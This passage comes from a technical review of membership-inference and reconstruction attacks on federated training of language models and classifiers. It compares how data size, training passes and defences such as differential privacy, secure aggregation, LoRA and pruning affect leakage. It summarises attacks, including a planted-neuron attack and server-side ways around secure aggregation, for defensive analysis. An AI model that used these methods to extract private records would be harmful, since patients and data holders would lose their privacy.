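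Repeated passes changed the result. The table combines three of the experiments by Hayes and colleagues.

| Model | Training texts | Passes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 2.2 million | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million parameters | 1.1 million | 1 | 0.628 |
| 44 million parameters | 1.1 million | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million parameters | 7 million | 1 | 0.573 |
| 140 million parameters | 7 million | 10 | 0.797 |
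| 140 million parameters | 524,000 | 1 | 0.604 |
| 140 million parameters | 524,000 | 2 | 0.864 |
| 140 million parameters | 524,000 | 3 | 0.944 |
| 140 million parameters | 524,000 | 13 | close to 1 |

After one pass, the smaller dataset in each pair leaked only slightly more than the larger one. For the larger model, reducing the data by a factor of 13 raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.604. A second pass over the smaller dataset raised it to 0.864, higher than the larger dataset reached after ten passes.

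One pass over 2.2 million texts took the same number of training steps as two passes over half of them, so the comparison is especially relevant to federations that fix the number of steps per client. Almost all the extra leakage appeared after the second pass.

A second pass over the training data raised the attack's AUC against the 44-million-parameter model. But at very low false positive rates, where only the attack's most confident predictions count, it found fewer members than after the first pass.

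Longer training also increased leakage in experiments on fine-tuned text classifiers. In *Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks*, Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) fine-tuned two small language models, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, to recognise hateful tweets and classify film reviews. They assumed that the organisation runs the attack and can develop it using 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. In two of the three combinations of model and dataset, leakage stopped rising after the sixth epoch.

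The larger of the two datasets leaked more. The attack on RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.798 on the 13,000 tweets and 0.630 on the 10,000 reviews. The tweet classifier was also less accurate on new texts, at 79% compared with 89%, so it may have had a wider generalisation gap. When datasets are similar in size, the difficulty of the task can evidently matter more than the number of records.

Amit and colleagues also varied the batch size from 16 to 256 over ten epochs, adjusting the learning rate to keep the models about equally accurate. Larger batches leaked less. They attribute this to averaging over more records, but training with the largest batches also involved one sixteenth as many updates as training with the smallest. Like Deng and colleagues' tests with larger batches, this experiment provides evidence about $b$ rather than $n_k$.

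### Secrets planted in a smaller collection

Rashid and colleagues tested their tampering attack on an actual federation of language models. The attacker reconstructed 162 of 200 planted texts (81%) when clients trained on the Penn Treebank, which includes newspaper articles, and fewer when they trained on a larger collection of Wikipedia text. An earlier version of the study, *FLTrojan* (2023), gives a best reconstruction rate of 71%.

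The comparison is only weak evidence about dataset size, because the two collections also differ in subject, style and vocabulary. A phone number may stand out more in one kind of text than in the other. If the number of clients stays the same, a smaller collection reduces both $n_k$ and $N$, so their effects cannot be separated. Like the study's other reconstruction results, this one cannot be converted into membership accuracy.

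### Local size or total size?

When one organisation trains a model alone, $n_k$ and $N$ are equal. Results from such experiments apply most directly to an outsider who attacks a federation's final model, which was trained on all $N$ records. They may also apply to a server that attacks one client's local model, but that model starts each round from parameters shaped by other clients' records, so it reflects more than the client's own $n_k$ records.

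| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | What the attacker examined | Measure | Size concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Németh and colleagues | Images per client | Passes, number of clients, mix of classes | Each client's last update | Correlation with attack advantage | Local |
| Deng and colleagues, split of CoLA | Sentences per client, number of clients | Total data, batch size | One client's gradient | AUC | Local |
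| Tobaben and colleagues | Examples per class, number of classes | Method of fine-tuning; epochs tuned | Finished image classifier | True positive rate minus false positive rate | Total |
| Ilić and colleagues | Training passages | Passes | Finished language model | AUC | Total |
| Hayes and colleagues, single pass | Training texts | Passes | Finished language model | AUC | Total |
| Hayes and colleagues, half the texts | Training texts and passes | Training steps | Finished language model | AUC | Total |
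| Rashid and colleagues | Text collection | Number of planted secrets | Global models altered by a participant | Secrets reconstructed | Both together |
| Amit and colleagues | Epochs, batch size, trained parameters | Dataset | Finished text classifier | AUC | Neither |

Németh and colleagues had every client make the same number of passes over its data, so small clients repeated their records no more often than large ones. Deng and colleagues had each client compute one gradient per round, which made small clients repeat their records more often, but repetition does not help the projection attack because it checks only a single gradient. Neither of these two experiments on local dataset size tested a loss-based attack on small clients that take as many steps as large ones, where the pre-training results suggest size would matter most.

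## What protects a client with few records?

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a record by any method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Its noise also makes the model less accurate, and clients with few records lose the most accuracy. Secure aggregation, LoRA and shorter training reduce accuracy less, but some attacks still work against each of them.

### A ceiling on attack accuracy

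A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies $\epsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Suppose $D$ contains the target note and $D'$ has another note in its place. If $S$ is the set of results that make the attacker answer "member", the definition says that $\text{TPR} \le e^{\epsilon}\,\text{FPR}$. Applying it to the results that make the attacker answer "non-member", with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, gives $1-\text{FPR} \le e^{\epsilon}(1-\text{TPR})$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives a ceiling on accuracy in a balanced test:

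$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR}}{2} \le \frac{e^{\epsilon}}{1+e^{\epsilon}}$$

| Privacy budget $\epsilon$ | Highest possible accuracy | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Many methods satisfy a slightly weaker version, $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, which adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition. The ceiling then becomes $(e^{\epsilon}+\delta)/(1+e^{\epsilon})$.

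A stated $\epsilon$ can give a weaker guarantee than it appears to. Some papers define it for adding or removing one record. The game above replaces a record, which takes two such changes, so $\epsilon$ doubles. The guarantee also weakens with each round. By simple addition, ten rounds at $\epsilon = 0.5$ give a total of $\epsilon = 5$, which raises the ceiling from 62% to 99.3%. More careful accounting can give a smaller total.

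### What the noise protects, and from whom

A per-record guarantee gives weaker protection to a patient with several records. If a patient has 12 notes, $\epsilon = 0.5$ per note amounts to $\epsilon = 6$ for all 12, which raises the ceiling on attack accuracy to 99.8%. Client-level privacy is stronger because it requires the probability of any result to stay almost the same when a client's whole dataset changes, so it covers every note and every patient at a hospital. The noise must then hide the hospital's entire update, and a hospital with 4,000 notes needs as much noise as one with 200.

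Noise that the server adds after averaging protects clients from one another and from outsiders, but the server has already seen the exact updates. A client that doesn't trust the server must add noise before sending anything, which is called local differential privacy.

Local noise, which each client adds to its own update, reduces accuracy more than noise added by a trusted server. If the server can protect the sum of $K$ updates by adding noise of standard deviation $s$, the average has noise of $s/K$. If each client adds that much noise to its own update instead, the average has noise of $s/\sqrt{K}$, which is ten times as much with 100 clients.

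### Why the same guarantee costs a small client more

DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, shortens each record's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to the sum. For a client that computes one gradient over its whole dataset, the result is

$$\tilde g_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \text{clip}_C\big(\nabla \ell(w; x_i)\big) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2C^2 I)$$

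The most that one record can change the sum is the same at every hospital, so every hospital needs the same $z$. When the sum is divided by $n_k$, each number in the average gradient has noise of $\sigma C/n_k$. A hospital with 200 notes therefore has 20 times as much noise in its average as one with 4,000, while the useful part of the gradient is about the same size.

Adding the same amount of noise to both hospitals' averages would leave the small one exposed. Suppose the noise limits the separation between member and non-member results at the large hospital to 0.2 standard deviations. Even an attacker who knows every other note is then right at most 54% of the time. At the small hospital, the same noise allows a separation of 4 standard deviations, and the attacker can be right 98% of the time.

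If both hospitals train in batches of 16, the noise in each averaged gradient is $\sigma C/16$ at both. But a given note is in 8% of the small hospital's batches and only 0.4% of the large one's. The small hospital therefore needs a larger $\sigma$ or fewer steps to reach the same $\epsilon$.

A federation can absorb some of this cost. If the server weights clients by size, the small hospital's noise enters the global model as

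$$\frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{\sigma C}{n_k} = \frac{\sigma C}{N}$$

which is no more than any other hospital contributes. A small hospital may therefore be able to use a level of noise that would ruin a model it trained alone. With equal client weights, its noise would dominate the average.

### The projection attack under noise and pruning

Deng and colleagues tested their projection attack, ProjRes, against two defences on a BERT model that clients trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. One defence capped the length of gradients at 1 and added noise. With the other, gradient pruning, clients sent only the largest numbers in each gradient. Without a defence, the attack had an AUC of 1.000 at a batch size of 16, and the model was 91.2% accurate at its task.

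| Defence | AUC, $b=1$ | AUC, $b=4$ | AUC, $b=16$ | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale 0.01 | 0.551 | 0.996 | 0.863 | 84.1% |
| Noise scale 0.1 | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.524 | 51.0% |
| Noise scale 1 | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 50.9% |
| Noise scale 1.5 | 0.545 | 0.504 | 0.511 | 55.7% |
| Pruning 70% | 1.000 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 90.7% |
| Pruning 90% | 0.954 | 0.714 | 0.550 | 89.3% |
| Pruning 99% | 0.730 | 0.694 | 0.537 | 87.6% |
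| Pruning 99.9% | 0.609 | 0.664 | 0.513 | 81.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, ProjRes "remains effective even under strong differential privacy defenses". These results contradict that, since the attack does little or no better than guessing once the noise scale reaches 0.1. But the model is also useless at that scale. Its loss is 0.714, worse than the 0.693 it would get by always giving each label a probability of 50%.

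The abstract's claim fits the start of training better. After one epoch, with a noise scale of 0.1, the attack still reached an AUC of 1.000 for batches of one sentence and 0.911 for batches of two. The model still makes many mistakes at that stage, so its gradients may be larger and stand out more from the noise. This might also explain why, oddly, the attack in the first row fails on single sentences but succeeds on batches of four. Once the model has learned a sentence well, that sentence's gradient may be too small to detect on its own.

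Deng and colleagues give noise scales but no $\epsilon$, so their results come with no formal privacy guarantee. How much a given noise scale protects the client depends on what the client shortens. If it shortens its whole update to length 1, replacing one record could change the update by up to 2, and noise of 0.1 would allow an attack with almost perfect accuracy. If it shortens each of 16 gradients to length 1 before averaging them, replacing one record could change the average by at most 0.125, and the same noise would limit attack accuracy in that round to about 73%.

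Pruning seems to offer a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Removing 99% of the numbers brought the AUC at a batch size of 16 close to chance and reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points. But pruning worked poorly on very small batches, and it is known to limit only the attacks that someone has tried. Deng and colleagues suggest designing versions of ProjRes that account for defences, and a server can easily see which numbers a client has removed.

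### The planted neuron under local noise

Vu and colleagues tested their active attacks against four methods of local differential privacy. Each client held 40 texts, and the privacy budget covered a single round. The table shows the attacks' accuracy, averaged over five language models.

| Attack | $\epsilon=10$ | $\epsilon=7.5$ | $\epsilon=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted neuron, whole text | 96% | 83% | 66% |
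| Planted neuron, single token | 90% | 74% | 58% |
| Attention | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Earlier attack with a trained network | 66% | 57% | 54% |
| Ceiling for any attack | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Vu and colleagues treat $\epsilon = 5$ as high privacy, and most of the attacks fail at that level. But the guarantee provides almost no protection there, because it would allow an attack with 99.3% accuracy. A client using $\epsilon = 5$ therefore depends on nobody having found a better attack.

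Training deeper layers instead of early ones is not a dependable defence either. At $\epsilon = 10$, the single-token attack on GPT-1 was 93% accurate in an early layer and 88% accurate in a late one, but on RoBERTa it was more accurate in the middle and late layers than in the early one.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, worked out how well the planted neuron must do when a client scrambles each record before computing its gradient. The attack can fail in two ways. The noise may move the target so far that the neuron no longer responds, or it may move another record close enough to set the neuron off. If $P$ is the probability that noise moves a record out of its own neighbourhood and $m$ is the number of values a scrambled record can take, then

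$$\text{advantage} \ge 1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{m-1}\right)P$$

A larger dataset weakens this guarantee for the attacker, because each additional record is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a client uses randomised response, which reports the true value with probability $e^{\epsilon}/(e^{\epsilon}+m-1)$ and otherwise a different value at random. With $m = 1{,}001$ possible values and $\epsilon = 10$, the attacker's guaranteed advantage is 0.95 against a client with 200 records and 0.78 against one with 4,000. With a billion possible values, the number of records would hardly matter. At $\epsilon = 5$ and 1,001 values, the formula gives a negative number for both clients, so the attacker has no guaranteed advantage.

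Nguyen and colleagues also attacked image models and found that noise strong enough to stop the attacks made the models considerably less accurate.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any one of them. Suppose hospital A has the number 5 and hospital B has 3. They agree on a random mask, say 17, which A adds to its number and B subtracts from its own. The server receives 22 and −14, which reveal nothing separately but add up to 8. Real protocols do this for every number in the update and use secret sharing to manage the masks.

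The masked messages themselves are useless to an attacker. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested a membership attack on image classifiers. Of the records the attack flagged as training data, about 60% to 70% were training data when it used clients' ordinary models, and about 50% were when it used masked ones.

Small clients have the most to gain from secure aggregation, because it hides their unweighted updates from the server. In the class-average model, an attack on the smallest hospital's own update was 60% accurate, compared with 52% on a size-weighted average. The protection depends on size weighting, which each hospital would have to apply before masking its update.

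A nonzero sum of the planted neuron's gradients still reveals that at least one client holds the target record, because the gradient is zero for every client without it. The projection attack should also work on the sum, since a sum of gradients is still a weighted sum of hidden vectors. Thirty clients with batches of 16 would look to the server like one client with a batch of 480, and ProjRes still worked at that size on short sentences with some kinds of trainable layer. Deng and colleagues did not test this, because they considered the overhead of secure aggregation too high for federated language models.

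Hiding individual updates does not hinder other participants or outsiders, who never saw those updates anyway. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) points out that hiding the messages does not limit what the released result reveals about a donor. In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), a participating company could still find out that someone had used a particular training sample. It could not tell which company had used it, as long as all of them took part in every round.

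That condition matters because changing the participants gives an attacker different sums to compare. If clients A and B take part in one round, A and C in the next, and B and C in a third, the attacker can calculate A's update by adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving the result. This is exact only if each client's update stays the same from round to round. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that membership inference is more accurate when the attacker isolates selected features of the updates rather than whole updates.

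Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by breaking the protocol's rules, however many clients take part.

Even an honest server that sees only one sum may learn a lot from it. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, treated the other clients' updates as noise that hides the target client's. The server knows two possible updates and has to decide which one the client sent. If the other updates add up to roughly normal noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the separation between the two possibilities $x$ and $x'$ is

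$$\sqrt{(x-x')^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-x')}$$

In one of their examples, 20 other clients send updates whose numbers are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the two candidates differ as much as possible. The separation is then $\sqrt{12d/20}$ for updates of $d$ numbers. The server would pick the right candidate about 89% of the time with 10 numbers and 99% of the time with 40. Additional clients add noise, but the server gets more evidence from updates with more parameters. For a LoRA update of 41.9 million numbers, reducing the separation to 1 would take about 500 million other clients.

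Ngo and colleagues also tested the attack on small models for census records and handwritten digits, and found that both kinds of error could be rare at once. Their server has an easier task than identifying a note, because it knows both candidate updates exactly and the two can be very different. A server would need to know all the client's other notes to construct such a pair for one note. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show how often a real server could identify a note.

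Ngo and colleagues recommend adding noise as well. The two defences work well together, because each client can add a small share of the noise and the server sees only the total. The federation then needs no more noise than a trusted server would add, and clients don't have to trust the server with their individual updates.

### LoRA, shorter training and merging small clients

Amit and colleagues compared several ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa as a text classifier. A single organisation trained each model, so the attacks correspond to those of an outsider.

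| Method | Film reviews: attack AUC | Film reviews: task accuracy | Tweets: attack AUC | Tweets: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.630 | 89.3% | 0.798 | 79.1% |
| Pruning during training | 0.578 | 84.2% | 0.580 | 74.5% |
| LoRA | 0.580 | 88.2% | 0.582 | 79.8% |
| Full fine-tuning with $\epsilon=2$ | 0.526 | 87.1% | 0.543 | 72.4% |
| LoRA with $\epsilon=2$ | 0.526 | 87.4% | 0.536 | 74.0% |

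On the tweets, LoRA removed most of the measurable leakage without reducing accuracy. Adding noise reduced leakage further but lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points. These datasets had 10,000 and 13,000 records. A client with 200 records would need far more noise relative to its gradient, so it would probably lose more accuracy.

LoRA also makes noise easier to tolerate, because the noise is added to fewer parameters. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the variance of the noise in the combined update doubled each time the LoRA rank doubled, from about 38 at rank 8 to 606 at rank 128. Their clients used $\epsilon = 25$, at which the privacy guarantee permits practically perfect attacks. Even with so weak a guarantee, the model's score under ordinary federated averaging fell from 44.6% to 42.5% on a general knowledge test and from 38.1% to 22.7% on a counterfactual reasoning test.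 Xu and colleagues describe the guarantee as strong, but they did not run a membership attack.

Shorter training also has measured benefits, but nobody appears to have measured how early stopping affects clients with few records in federated training of language models. Early stopping should help these clients most when every client takes the same number of steps, because clients with fewer records then repeat each record more often.

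Sending updates more often makes the projection attack easier, because a client that trains for less time before each update puts fewer hidden vectors into it. For a small client, one full pass over its data per round, with few rounds, is probably a reasonable compromise, but it would not stop the planted-neuron attack.

Merging small clients might protect them, but this is untested. If four hospitals with 200 notes each acted as one client with 800, the class-average model predicts that the accuracy of an attack on their update would fall from 60% to 55%. Pooling the notes themselves would defeat the purpose of the federation, but the hospitals could use secure aggregation among themselves and send the server only their combined update. If each hospital computes one gradient over all its notes, the average weighted by dataset size equals the gradient over the pooled notes.

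### Can more data replace formal protection?

Tobaben and colleagues estimated how many examples per class a model trained without added noise would need to match the protection of several privacy budgets. These estimates are again for image classifiers with two classes.

| $\epsilon$ to match | Average record, 10% false positive rate | Average record, 1% | Average record, 0.1% | Most exposed record, 10% |
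|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 35 million |
| 1 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |

A hospital with 200 notes split equally between two classes has 100 examples per class, fewer than any entry in the table requires. A hospital with 4,000 notes has 2,000 per class. That is enough to match $\epsilon = 0.5$ for its average patient at a 10% false positive rate, but too few to match even the weaker $\epsilon = 1$ at a 1% rate. No hospital could protect its most exposed patient this way, since that would take 14 million notes in total.

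These comparisons overstate how well large datasets protect records. The table uses the worst leakage that each $\epsilon$ permits, but Tobaben and colleagues warn that models actually trained with that $\epsilon$ would leak far less. The estimates also assume that the attacker doesn't know the other training records, whereas differential privacy holds even if the attacker knows all of them.

More fine-tuning data may not reduce leakage from every language model. Amit and colleagues found that the attack's AUC generally fell with more data for RoBERTa, but they did not see the same trend for Flan-T5.

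Tobaben and colleagues note that training with differential privacy often loses almost no accuracy when there are tens of thousands of examples per class and a good pre-trained model. A client with enough data to consider training without noise can therefore usually add noise and lose little accuracy.
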